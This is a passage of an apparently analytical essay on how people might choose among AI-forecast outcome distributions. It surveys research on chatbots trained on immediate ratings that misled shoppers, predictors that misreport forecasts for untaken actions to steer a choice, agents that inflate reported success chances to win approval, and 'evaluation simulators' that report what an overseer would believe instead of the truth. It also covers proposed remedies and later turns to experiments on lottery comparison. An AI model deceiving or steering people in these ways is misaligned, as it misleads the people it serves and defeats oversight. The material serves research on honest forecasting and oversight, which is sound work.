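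Other outcomes can't be undone. A low rating after a fatal accident may improve the next recommendation, but it doesn't help the people who died, and if the outcome kills the judge, the judge can't give a rating. For a decision that people face only once, the scheme protects them only if the adviser already predicts the rating correctly and optimizes for it. Many results also take years to appear.

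Hanson had a similar argument with the legal scholar Michael Abramowicz, who proposed a "predictocracy" in which markets forecast whether later decision makers will approve of a policy. These decision makers need no formula for welfare, so they can consider things that are hard to measure. Hanson replied in *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy* that voters' illusions distort their verdicts on past policies almost as easily as their views on future ones. If one market forecast that a policy would raise the official welfare measure and another forecast that people would later regret the policy, Abramowicz would tentatively suspect that the measure was missing something. Abramowicz says Hanson would instead suspect that the later decision makers would overlook one of the policy's effects.

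Hanson also argued that a simple written measure may fit people's values better than their own case-by-case judgments do. If those judgments contain large errors, a simple curve through them can be closer to the truth than the individual points. Standard regression theory gives a rough idea of when this works. Suppose each of *n* judgments has an independent error with variance *σ*², and someone fits a rule with *k* adjustable numbers to them. The rule's average squared error on those cases is about

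*b*² + *σ*²*k*/*n*,

where *b*² is the average squared error that would remain even with perfect data, because the rule is too simple. The judgments themselves have an average squared error of *σ*². With 100 judgments and five adjustable numbers, the rule wins if *b*² is below 0.95*σ*². But this works only for errors that vary from case to case. If people underrate rare disasters in every judgment, the fitted rule will underrate them too.

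### Simulated hindsight

A person can sometimes judge results without living through them if an AI simulates what would happen. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this idea to train shopping chatbots. In each task, a customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses among three products or buys nothing. The chatbot can see the products' features, but the customer has to ask about them. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the customer chooses, sees a simulated result and only then gives feedback.

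An immediate rating depends on what the customer believes after the conversation, so the chatbot can raise it by making the products sound better than they are. The simulated result comes from a separate model of the world, and the chatbot can't improve it by making false claims as long as the designers keep the conversation out of that model's input.

For training, Liang and colleagues had a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, play the customer and simulate the results. They scored the customer's benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. When a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B was trained with immediate feedback, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but average benefit fell to −0.71. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction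 was only 0.41, but benefit was 0.18. Benefit was still 0.12 when the small model simulated the results itself, so the method still worked with a less accurate simulator.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people test chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Each person used a version trained in one of the two ways.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
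| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People could hardly tell the chatbots apart before they knew the result. This supports Oesterheld's worry that a system rewarded for how things look beforehand will learn to make them look good. It is weaker evidence that people judge outcomes better than distributions, because nobody in the study saw a distribution. The customers were relying on a chatbot that might be lying, and an honest forecast would have shown that the television lacked 8K resolution.

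The method also depends on how far ahead the simulation runs. Liang and colleagues prove that the error in comparing two policies is at most *γ*^(*N*+1)(*r*₁ − *r*₀)/(1 − *γ*). *N* is the number of steps the judge sees, *γ* is the discount factor that makes later steps count for less, and *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With *γ* = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 10, and the error is at most 1.09 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. Detecting a harm that appears slowly therefore requires a long simulation, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated events with many stages may need a more adaptive method.

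Simulation avoids irreversible harm during training, but the judge has to trust the simulator, much as someone choosing from a menu has to trust the predictor. She also sees only the outcomes that the simulator draws. With one draw for each recommendation of policy B, she would see the loss about once in a hundred times, so a designer who wants her to judge the loss would have to simulate it on purpose.

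## Whether a predictor stays honest when its forecasts decide the choice

Forecasts help a person choose only if the predictor reports the probabilities that it believes. The usual way to encourage this is to train or pay the predictor by a scoring rule, such as the logarithmic rule in the previous section. Under that rule, a predictor that believes an event has probability *q* and reports *p* has an expected score of

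*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*).

The derivative of the expected score with respect to *p* is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only at *p* = *q*, so the predictor does best by reporting its belief. A rule like this one, where only the honest report maximizes the expected score, is strictly proper. A rule is merely proper if other reports can tie with the honest one but none can beat it. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that such a rule may be useless. For example, paying an expert $5 regardless of the forecast is proper, but gives the expert no financial reason to be honest.

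Strictly proper scoring rules give higher average scores to honest forecasts when events are more predictable. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest forecast scores about −0.69 on average if the event has probability 0.5, about −0.56 if it has probability 0.25, and 0 if the outcome is certain. This is harmless when a predictor can't influence what it has to predict, but a predictor whose forecasts decide a choice can steer the person toward an action with easily predicted results.

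### The forecasts that nobody checks

A person with a menu takes one action and sees one outcome, so nobody ever scores the forecasts for the other actions. In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed with a small example why this matters. Action 1 brings a good outcome with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.25. If the predictor is honest, the person takes action 1, and the predictor's expected score is ln 0.5, about −0.69. If it reports 0.2 for action 1 and stays honest about action 2, she takes action 2, and its expected score is

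0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 ≈ −0.56.

The lie raises the predictor's score and halves her chance of a good outcome. She can't discover the lie because she never takes action 1. Any records she kept would make the predictor look perfectly honest, since its forecasts for the actions she took were all accurate.

The incentive to mislead can be much larger. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a best action with many equally likely outcomes and another action that is certain to lead to one bad outcome. With ten outcomes and a version of the quadratic scoring rule, an honest forecast scores 0.1 on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one.

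Othman and Sandholm proved, in Hudson's restatement, that no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper for a person who consults a single predictor and always takes the action whose forecast she likes best. A scoring rule is symmetric if relabeling the outcomes doesn't change the score, so the score doesn't depend on which outcomes are good. It is quasi-strictly proper for her if maximizing the expected score always leads her to the action she would prefer if she knew the truth, with an honest forecast for that action, and if complete honesty is one way for the predictor to achieve that maximum.

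These conditions are already lenient, because they allow lies about the other actions as long as the lies don't change her choice.

Markets have the same problem. In futarchy, Hanson's system of government by betting markets, trades on a policy count only if the policy goes ahead. Chen and colleagues describe a company that uses such markets to choose between solar and wind energy. Each trader earns the improvement in score over the previous forecast. The current forecasts are a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If he corrects the solar forecast and leaves wind alone, the company invests in wind, where he improved nothing, and he earns nothing. If he also claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company invests in solar, which he considers the worse option, and he can expect to earn 2/9 under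 the quadratic rule.

The person can get around the theorem by giving up one of its conditions. She can choose partly at random, score outcomes by how good they are, or consult more than one predictor.

### Choosing partly at random

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honest forecasts strictly best for every action only if every action has some chance of being taken. If an action has no chance of being taken, two experts who disagree only about whether it is excellent or terrible have the same best report, so at least one of them must be lying if both give it.

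If every action has some chance of being taken, the person can divide the predictor's score by the probability with which she took the action. Suppose she takes action 1 with probability 0.99 and action 2 with probability 0.01. The division cancels those probabilities, so the expected total is the sum of the two expected scores. For an honest predictor, that is −0.69 − 0.56 = −1.25. Reporting 0.2 for action 1 lowers the sum to about −1.48. Steering her choice no longer helps the predictor, because the sum doesn't depend on how likely she is to take each action. Chen and colleagues compare her to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If any question might be graded, and the unlikely ones count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

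With this method, she must sometimes take terrible actions. If the list includes 20 disastrous actions and she gives each a one in 10,000 chance, she will take one of them about once in 500 decisions. She can lower these probabilities, and she can set them after reading the forecasts, but she can't make them zero. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to this and may not know the exact probabilities of their choices. Training a predictor this way would also take a lot of data, because the rare actions would hardly ever come up.

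### Selling the predictor a share of the results

The second way to keep the predictor honest is to base its score on how good the outcome is for the person. Oesterheld and Conitzer characterize all the payment schemes that never give an expert a reason to recommend a worse action or misreport an action's prospects. In effect, every such scheme gives or sells the expert shares in the person's project, and each share pays, say, $1 per unit of utility the person gets.

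If each share costs more than the last, the number the expert buys shows how good he thinks the action is. In one simple version, the expert reports an expected utility *m*, the action turns out to have utility *y*, and he receives *my* − *m*²/2. If he expects *y* to average *μ*, his best report is *m* = *μ*, which earns *μ*²/2 on average. In the earlier example, policy A brings 50 for certain, and policy B averages 50.4 if the rare loss counts as 900. He can expect 1,250 from recommending A and about 1,270 from B, so he recommends B and reports 50.4.

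He has no reason to mention the one percent chance of a loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a scheme that never encourages bad recommendations can't strictly reward honesty about any feature of the recommended action's outcomes other than their expected value, such as their variance or the probability of a particular disaster. A bonus for predicting such details would tempt the expert to recommend actions whose details are easy to predict. These schemes therefore don't distinguish a certain 50 from an even chance of 0 or 100, although a person reading a menu might care a great deal about the difference. Oesterheld's arrangement in the previous section avoids this by having a second predictor make the forecast after the first has settled the action.

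*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a small exception, for a person who knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some amount Δ. She can pay the expert her utility plus an accuracy bonus that never exceeds Δ. Recommending a worse action would then lower his payment by more than he could gain from easier predictions, so he recommends the best action and describes its outcomes honestly. This is compatible with Oesterheld and Conitzer's result because their schemes have to work whatever the expert believes. But the expected utilities of policies A and B differ by only 0.4, while their outcomes span a range of 960. The bonus would be at most about 1/2,400 of that range, and the person would have to know the size of the gap before hearing any forecast.

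Paying for recommendations also limits whose preferences the expert can serve. Chen and colleagues prove that the method works only if the person's preferences can be represented by a convex function, under which a random mixture of two lotteries never scores higher than the average of their scores. Everyone who maximizes expected utility meets this condition, but the regulator from an earlier section, who capped the chance of disaster, does not, because she preferred a coin toss between two options to either option alone.

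### Two predictors in competition

Hudson keeps the symmetric scoring rule and adds a second predictor. Each of *n* predictors forecasts the outcome of every action, the person takes an action, and predictor *i* receives

*S*ᵢ = *s*(*p*ᵢ, *o*) − (1/(*n* − 1)) Σ *s*(*p*ⱼ, *o*),

where *o* is the outcome, *p*ᵢ is predictor *i*'s forecast for the action taken, *s* is an ordinary strictly proper rule, and the sum runs over the other predictors. With two predictors, each receives its own score minus its rival's. An easily predicted action raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains by steering the person toward it.

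In the main theorem, the person is optimistic. If the predictors disagree about an action, she believes the more favorable forecast, and she takes the action that looks best. The proof starts from the fact that an honest predictor can always expect a score of at least zero, because no rival's forecast can beat the truth on average, whatever action she takes. The two scores add up to zero, so both predictors expect exactly zero in any equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its report alone. If either predictor could expect more than zero, the situation is therefore not an equilibrium.

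In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose both predictors report 0.2 for action 1, whose true probability is 0.5. The person takes action 2 and both predictors score zero. But if one of them switches to 0.5, she takes action 1. The honest predictor then expects −0.69 and its rival expects

0.5 ln 0.2 + 0.5 ln 0.8 ≈ −0.92,

so the honest one gains about 0.22. Or suppose that one predictor reports 0.6 for action 2, whose true probability is 0.25, to make her take it. An honest rival then gains about 0.25. In every equilibrium, she takes the action that is really best for her and gets honest forecasts for it from both predictors.

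Forecasts for the other actions can still be wrong, though not wildly. If one predictor's forecast for an action is far off, its rival can profit by making the action look good enough that the person takes it. Hudson also shows that if the person chooses at random among several actions, under mild conditions on how she does it, she gets honest forecasts for all of them. She can leave out any action she would be unwilling to take, whereas Chen and colleagues' method requires her to risk taking even disastrous ones. Under a different rule, she always takes an action that the predictors disagree about, if there is one. This makes honesty strictly best for every action, but even slight errors in the forecasts would lead her to take actions arbitrarily.

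Hudson also proves that a symmetric scoring rule must be zero-sum if it rewards honesty once the action is fixed and is quasi-strictly proper when combined with some way of choosing the action. Developers are therefore unlikely to get honest conditional forecasts by accident.

All of this assumes that the predictors share the same information, and in the proofs they all know the true probabilities. Suppose one predictor knows nothing and reports 0.5 for both actions, and the person averages the forecasts, which Hudson proves works for two equally informed predictors if her preferences satisfy independence. If the informed predictor honestly reports 0.5 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2, the averages are 0.5 and 0.375. She takes action 1, and both predictors get the same expected score. If the informed predictor instead reports 0.2 for action 1, that average falls to 0.35 and she takes action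 2. The informed predictor's expected score is then −0.56 and its rival's is −0.69, so lying puts it 0.13 ahead.

Two copies of one model have nearly identical information, so Hudson considers the assumption less worrying in that case. But copies that expect each other to make the same forecast would expect to score zero whether or not they lie, so the competition would give them no reason to be honest.

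Hudson tested the method in a toy environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A randomly initialized neural network supplied the true probabilities. A simulated person with random preferences chose among the actions, favoring those that looked better, and the training let each predictor learn how its forecasts affected her choice. Without competition, the predictor became very accurate about the actions she took. However, its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and her utility stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy and her utility rose.

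In a second experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of a model reduced the manipulation faster than training that only removed the reward for it. This modestly supports the method, because it worked even though the two versions disagreed somewhat. However, the simulated person chose at random under a softmax rule, so the main tests don't cover someone who always takes the best-looking action. Hudson lists larger environments and predictors with different information as the next problems.

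### Forecasts that change what they predict

Researchers call a forecast performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. Hudson proposed conditional forecasts as a remedy, and Boeken and colleagues worked out when this remedy succeeds.

Suppose a hospital asks how likely a patient is to have complications after surgery. If the forecast is 20 percent or more, nurses watch her closely and her true risk is 10 percent. Otherwise they don't, and it is 30 percent. No single forecast can therefore be correct. The hospital can avoid this problem by asking for two forecasts, one with close monitoring and one without, because the predictor can then correctly answer 10 percent for the first and 30 percent for the second.

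Boeken and colleagues prove a general version of this. If we know only which things influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the forecast affects the outcome solely through the choice of action. "Surgery" fails this test because it doesn't specify the monitoring. The professor's question fails too, because he asked only about restaurants and the forecast could still influence what he ordered. A loosely described action therefore lets a predictor influence a person even after she has chosen it, and competition over the listed actions can't remove influence over details the list omits. More detailed descriptions might not be enough, because the nurses could react to the forecast in some way that nobody had listed.

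Even when a correct forecast exists, the predictor may have no reason to report it. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule (apart from trivial ones) encourages correct forecasts for every way people might react. In their proof, people take an unpredictable action whenever the forecasts are close to the truth, and a predictable one if the forecasts are wrong in a particular way. The predictor then scores better by lying, even about the action people take. Few people would react this perversely, so the theorem mostly matters when the predictor's designers don't know how people will use its forecasts.

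Their remedy is to remove the reward for predictability. If an event has probability *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected squared error is

(*p* − *f*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is and the second how unpredictable the event is. If the person estimates the second term from repeated trials and subtracts it, a predictor can no longer improve its score by choosing an event that is easier to predict. The estimate requires at least two observed outcomes for each action, so the method suits a bank that approves payments better than a patient who has one operation. The method also leaves the predictor in Othman and Sandholm's example indifferent between honesty and the lie about action 1, because both lead to a correct forecast for the action taken and so have an expected penalty of zero.

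### A conditional probability need not be a causal effect

Even an honest and accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a company is deciding whether to close a factory. There is an 80% chance that the company is sound and worth $100 million, and a 20% chance that it is in trouble and worth $50 million. Closing the factory would add $5 million in either case. The board is waiting for a confidential audit and will close the factory only if the audit shows that the company is in trouble.

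A predictor with information about the board's habits but not the audit forecasts that the company will be worth $55 million if the board closes the factory and $100 million if it doesn't. Both forecasts are correct, and a proper scoring rule would reward them. But someone who treats the difference between them as the effect of closing the factory would conclude that closing it lowers the company's value by $45 million. Prices in Hanson's conditional markets could mislead people in the same way, because trades count only if the condition is met, and its being met may reveal something about the company.

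Boeken and colleagues rule this out by assuming that no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. That is reasonable if the person decides using only the forecasts, or the forecasts and a random draw, because her choice then carries no information that the predictor lacks. The assumption is doubtful if she also uses her own knowledge, and that knowledge is one of the main reasons to let a person choose.

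There is a possible remedy in Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, where a person has private evidence and the expert makes a separate recommendation and forecast for each thing she might have observed. The factory's predictor could likewise give four forecasts. If the company is sound, it will be worth $105 million with the closure and $100 million without it. If it is in trouble, it will be worth $55 million with the closure and $50 million without it. The board would then see that closing helps in both cases, but only because the predictor knew what the audit might find.

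### Predictors that want a particular decision

So far the predictor has optimized only its score, but an AI agent that proposes its own actions may also have an incentive to get them approved. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) study an agent that picks an action, reports how likely that action is to succeed, and goes ahead only if the reported chance is high enough. They prove that the agent can't always choose the most rewarding action, report its true chance of success and get approval if, for some tasks, that chance is below the approval threshold. On those tasks, people would refuse permission if the agent reported honestly.

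That much follows almost directly from the definitions, but how far the agent will exaggerate is more informative. If accuracy is scored by squared error and the threshold for approval is 0.8, an agent whose true chance is 0.6 loses (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 by claiming 0.8. It will make that claim if approval is worth more than 0.04 to it. Small exaggerations are also hard to detect. The number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration, so detecting one a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many. Lovén and colleagues tested five predictions in 540 configurations of an experiment in which language models produced several answers and a scoring formula picked one. The results supported all five, as did results from two further families of models.

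The person can't avoid the problem by choosing a better approval rule. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) prove that the rule that serves her best itself makes honesty unprofitable. She wants to approve every action above some chance of success and refuse the rest. She can't do that with a rule that makes the probability of approval rise linearly with the reported chance of success, and any other useful rule rewards some agents for exaggerating.

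She can still make the right choices when agents exaggerate. Suppose she wants to approve actions with at least a 0.4 chance of success, accuracy is scored by squared error, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent. She sets the approval threshold at a reported chance of 0.7. An agent whose true chance is exactly 0.4 would lose (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09 by claiming 0.7, so it just breaks even. Agents with better chances claim at least 0.7, while those with worse chances would lose more by claiming 0.7 than they would gain from approval. She therefore approves exactly the right actions, although every agent with a true chance between 0.4 and 0.7 falsely reports 0.7.

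This result assumes that an action either succeeds or fails, that the agent knows the exact chance of success, and that the person commits to the rule beforehand. She also needs to know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy. If approval were worth more than 0.36 in the example, an agent whose action has a 0.4 chance of success would gain even by claiming certainty, and no fixed bar would work.

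The trick helps someone who only has to say yes or no. It is much less useful for comparing lotteries, because the true probability behind a reported 0.7 could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, and the person needs the actual figure to weigh the chance of success against the size of the loss. Zero-sum scoring doesn't restore that figure, because it cancels the part of the score that depends on predictability but not the value that both predictors may place on the same decision. Lovén and Tarkoma find that competition helps only by making misreporting easier to detect, since it looks suspicious when many agents report exactly the same number. The surest protection is a predictor with no stake in the choice beyond its score, but nobody has proved that training will produce one.

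### Outcomes that people can't observe

A scoring rule compares a forecast with a record of what happened, and the record can be wrong. In the thought experiment about the diamond, a camera fooled by a screen would confirm a forecast that the diamond was safe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem of getting an AI to report its beliefs about things people can't observe, and proves two theorems about it.

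Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns to say whether computer code is correct. An engineer checks its answers during training, but later it sees code with errors too subtle for her to find. An honest AI would report those errors, while one that had learned to predict what the engineer would say would call the code correct. They call this second kind of AI an evaluation simulator.

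The first theorem covers training in which the engineer makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict. Any AI that always gives the best-scoring answer is then an evaluation simulator, because an honest one would lose points whenever the engineer was wrong. In the second theorem, the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. The honest AI and the simulator then give identical answers throughout training. If the training method does not favor one equally capable AI over another, it may produce either one.

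The second theorem shows that a risk exists but doesn't estimate its size, so the paper's title overstates the result. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that examine an AI's internal workings, or training that happens to favor honest systems for some other reason, such as their simplicity. Friedl and colleagues also make the developers' task easier by assuming that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. An AI with very different concepts might not have an honest answer to give.

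These theorems limit what any scoring rule can do for a person choosing from a menu of predicted outcomes. The incentives described above apply when people can reliably check the listed outcomes, such as deaths or bank balances. But if the outcome is that patients are well cared for, and what gets recorded is a supervisor's belief about their care, even perfect incentives only produce an honest forecast of that belief.

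## How well people read and compare whole distributions

Even an honest forecast is useful only if the reader can tell whether she prefers it to the alternatives. Caspar Oesterheld doubted that people can do this well. Economists and psychologists have long studied a simpler version of the task, mostly with gambles for small amounts of money.

### Every display leaves something out

If an outcome consists of the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, a full forecast for one action contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities, so people can only read a summary that somebody has chosen. The obvious summary gives the probability of each "yes" separately, which takes ten numbers per action but leaves out which answers tend to occur together. Suppose each "yes" means that a different harm occurs, and each harm has a probability of 1 percent. If no two harms occur together, the chance of at least one is 10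 percent. If they are independent, it is 9.6 percent. If they always occur together, it is 1 percent, but then all ten happen at once. A hospital that can cope with any single harm but not with several would much prefer the first case to the last, but the ten numbers are the same in all three cases.

Most experiments avoid this problem by using lotteries with a few outcomes, all in dollars, so they measure how well people do when the task is fairly easy.

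### How often people pick the wrong lottery

Mistakes are hard to count in ordinary choices, because an odd choice may reflect an unusual taste. Enke and Shubatt (2023), in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, avoided this problem by asking people which lottery would pay the most on average if a computer ran it many times. A correct answer could earn them $10. The 1,148 participants made about 57,000 decisions on 2,220 problems, nearly all of which had two lotteries with at most seven outcomes each. On the average problem, 27 percent of the answers were wrong, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing between two lotteries. These answers include some made with outside help, which 23 percent of participants admitted to using on at least some problems.

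The best predictor of mistakes was a measure that Enke and Shubatt call excess dissimilarity. For lotteries A and B, it is

*d* = ∫ |*F*_A(*x*) − *F*_B(*x*)| d*x* − |E(A) − E(B)|,

where *F*(*x*) is the probability of getting *x* or less and E is the average payout. The integral has a simple interpretation. Line up each lottery's results from worst to best, and take the average gap between the two lotteries at each rank. Subtracting the difference in averages leaves the part of the gap that comes from the lotteries having different strengths and weaknesses.

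In one of Enke and Shubatt's examples, lottery A pays $20 with probability 0.8. It is easier to compare with a lottery that pays $21 with probability 0.7 than with one that pays $70 with probability 0.21, although both alternatives average $14.70. The excess dissimilarity is 1.4 in the first comparison and 21 in the second. They estimate that this difference alone adds about 12 percentage points to the error rate. Increasing the number of outcomes in both lotteries from two to seven matters less, adding about four points if everything else stays the same.

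This is a problem for menus. Comparisons are easy when one lottery dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good at every rank, because excess dissimilarity is then zero. But the filters that keep a menu short, such as those of Röpke and colleagues, delete dominated options. The remaining options have different strengths and weaknesses, which makes them the hardest to compare. For policies A and B from the earlier example, excess dissimilarity is 19 if the rare loss is 900, but it would be 0.2 if B's rare outcome were instead a benefit of 40.

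Small error rates also add up in a long search. Hudson's method finds the best of a million actions in about 20 comparisons, but a person keeps her true favorite only if she gets every comparison involving it right. If her errors are independent, she would keep it 36 percent of the time with a 5 percent error rate, and about once in 500 searches with a 27 percent error rate. Losing the favorite may matter little if the action that replaces it is nearly as good, but her final choice may still differ considerably from the one she would have made with perfect understanding.

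### Noise or dislike

Enke and Shubatt found that people who struggle with a lottery tend to choose more or less at random rather than avoid it. In problems with one lottery and one safe payment, the lottery's complexity was not correlated with how often people picked it. Complexity made people pick the lottery less often when it was the right answer (a correlation of −0.42) and more often when it was the wrong one (0.46).

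Enke and Shubatt found the same pattern in ordinary choices, where people pick whichever lottery they like. Most of this evidence comes from *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), for which Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected enough choices to search for theories that explain them with machine learning. Enke and Shubatt used 10,423 problems from that study, with nearly a million decisions. Two of the problems they single out look alike.

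| Lottery | Safe alternative | Difference in averages | Share choosing the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18 (99%) or $33 (1%) | $25 | about $7 | 9% |
| $8 (75%) or $52 (25%) | $26 | $7 | 42% |

Some of the 42 percent may have wanted a chance at $52. But participants faced each problem five times in a row, and someone with a settled preference should give the same answer every time. The share of people who contradicted themselves at least once was 35 percentage points higher on the most complex problems than on the least complex. Enke and Shubatt left out problems where the averages were nearly equal, so indifference probably explains little of this inconsistency.

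Random errors can shift support from good options to bad ones instead of cancelling out across a menu. If nearly everyone rejects a bad option when it is easy to understand, confusion can only make it more popular. A good option that is hard to understand loses support for the same reason. But taking the majority judgment of several people can reduce random errors. If five independent readers each have a 27 percent chance of misjudging a pair of lotteries, the majority will be wrong only about 13 percent of the time. This works only for errors that differ from reader to reader.

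Other economists think that people really do dislike complexity. In *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026), the value of a lottery *p* is

*V*(*p*) = E_*p*[*u*] − *λC*(*p*),

where *u* is the person's utility function, *C* measures how complex the lottery is and *λ* is how much she dislikes complexity. If the rare loss in policy B counts as 900, B averages only 0.4 more than A. Anyone whose penalty for B's complexity is larger than that takes A, although her own utility function favors B. Whether that is a mistake depends on why she dislikes complexity. She may want to avoid the effort of working out what B is worth, in which case a better explanation would change her mind.

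The theory is also hard to apply without agreement on what makes a lottery complex. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) shows that different definitions lead to different predictions about insurance choices and about what happens when a display splits one event into several. The designer of a menu has to make many decisions of this kind, such as whether to list "a loss" or to list "a loss from fire" and "a loss from flood" separately.

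People may also switch to a different method of choosing as lotteries get more outcomes. *Testing Models of Complexity Aversion* (Georgalos and Nabil, 2025) reanalyzed an experiment on lotteries with different numbers of outcomes. For most participants, a model in which people pick from a set of simple rules of thumb predicted choices best, ahead of models in which people weigh every outcome and subtract something for complexity. Error rates from lotteries with seven outcomes may therefore be a poor guide to error rates for forecasts with a thousand.

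### Whether odd choices are mistakes

People depart from average payouts in systematic ways when they choose under risk. They tend to pay more than the average payout for a small chance of a gain and less than the average for a large chance. With losses, they tend to pay more than the average loss to avoid a small chance and less than the average to avoid a large one. This fourfold pattern helped to inspire prospect theory, the best-known account of how people choose under risk. People also give losses more weight than equal gains, which is called loss aversion. If these patterns reflect what people want, choosing from a menu of predicted distributions serves their wishes better than an objective that ignores the patterns, but if the patterns are mistakes, people are liable to make them when they choose from the menu.

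*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) separates mistakes from tastes about risk by comparing lotteries with versions that have no risk. Participants saw descriptions of 100 boxes containing money and said how much the set was worth to them. In the lottery version, they received the contents of one box chosen at random. In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, they received the average of all the boxes. For example, if 90 boxes hold $25 and ten are empty, the lottery is a 90 percent chance of $25, while the mirror pays exactly $22.50. Tastes about risk can't affect what a mirror is worth, so anyone who values it at any other amount is making a mistake.

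People made much the same mistakes with mirrors as they seemed to make with lotteries. The fourfold pattern was 97 percent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80 percent as strong. People who showed these patterns strongly in one version also tended to do so in the other (a correlation of 0.62). If the patterns came from attitudes to risk, people should show them in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14 percent of participants did. The study had 673 participants, 184 of them in the main experiment. Oprea concluded that the patterns are largely mistakes people make because lotteries are hard to value.

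Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) argued in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity Comment* that the experiment was simply confusing. Three quarters of participants made at least one error on questions checking whether they understood the payments. The remaining quarter mostly valued mirrors correctly and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that 21 percent of participants, compared with about 3 percent in earlier experiments, gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 above a 90 percent chance of $25.

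Confusion can also produce the fourfold pattern by itself. Someone who names random prices between $0 and $25 will average $12.50. That is far too much for a 10 percent chance of $25, which is worth $2.50 on average, and far too little for a 90 percent chance, which is worth $22.50.

Oprea (2025) replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the critics got their result by looking at medians. Among people who made no errors on the questions, the average valuation of the mirrors still departed from the correct amount in the direction prospect theory predicts in all ten tasks. About three quarters of all departures went in that direction. Oprea also pointed out that the questions were meant to teach people the rules. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before continuing, and the error rate fell by more than half as they went through the questions.

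However, the averages aren't conclusive, because a minority who answer at random can shift the mean. Suppose that 80 people correctly value a mirror at $2.50, and 20 others answer at random and average $12.50. The median is $2.50, but the mean is $4.50. Most mistakes went in the predicted direction, but that is also weak evidence, because in the eight tasks that test the fourfold pattern, purely random answers between $0 and $25 (or the equivalent losses) would go in that direction more than 80 percent of the time. People who are careless with lotteries would tend to be careless with mirrors too, which could explain at least part of the correlation.

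*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, a series of experiments with more than 4,000 participants. It covers two other patterns, the tendency to avoid risk even when little money is at stake and the common ratio effect, in which people who prefer a safe option to a gamble switch to the gamble when the chances of winning fall by the same proportion for both. One experiment, with 1,200 people, closely followed Oprea's design but used bags of tickets instead of boxes. People with no bias toward the safer option, or toward its counterpart in the mirrors, would have chosen it half the time.

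| Group | Chose the safer lottery | Chose its counterpart in mirrors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 78% | 60% |
| With a reminder that mirrors involve no risk | 76% | 53% |
| No errors on the comprehension questions | 81% | 49% |

People who understood the mirrors showed no bias with them, yet they avoided risk in the lotteries as much as anyone else. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that the patterns appear in mirrors mainly because some people mistake them for lotteries.

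This is strong evidence against explaining risk aversion as arithmetic error. It counts less against Oprea's view of the fourfold pattern, which Bernheim and colleagues didn't test. But the critics' results for people who made no errors also cast doubt on the strong version of that view. Nobody in the dispute denies that people make many mistakes. In the 1,200-person experiment, participants picked the smaller of two certain payments about 30 percent of the time when they had to work out the amounts themselves.

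An AI can fairly easily reduce that kind of mistake by doing the arithmetic. People can also be more careful. In the main experiment, Bernheim and colleagues had some participants fill in a table of what each option would pay before they chose, and others afterwards. Those who filled it in first picked the smaller certain payment 11 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the others. A menu could ask people to state what could happen under each action before they select one.

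It would also help if people knew when they were confused. In Enke and Shubatt's experiment, people thought on average that they had an 18 percent chance of being wrong, but they were wrong 27 percent of the time. They tended to feel less sure about the problems that more people got wrong (a correlation of 0.49). Bernheim and colleagues warn that low confidence often has nothing to do with a bad decision. Many participants said they were unsure because they couldn't know what the lottery would pay.

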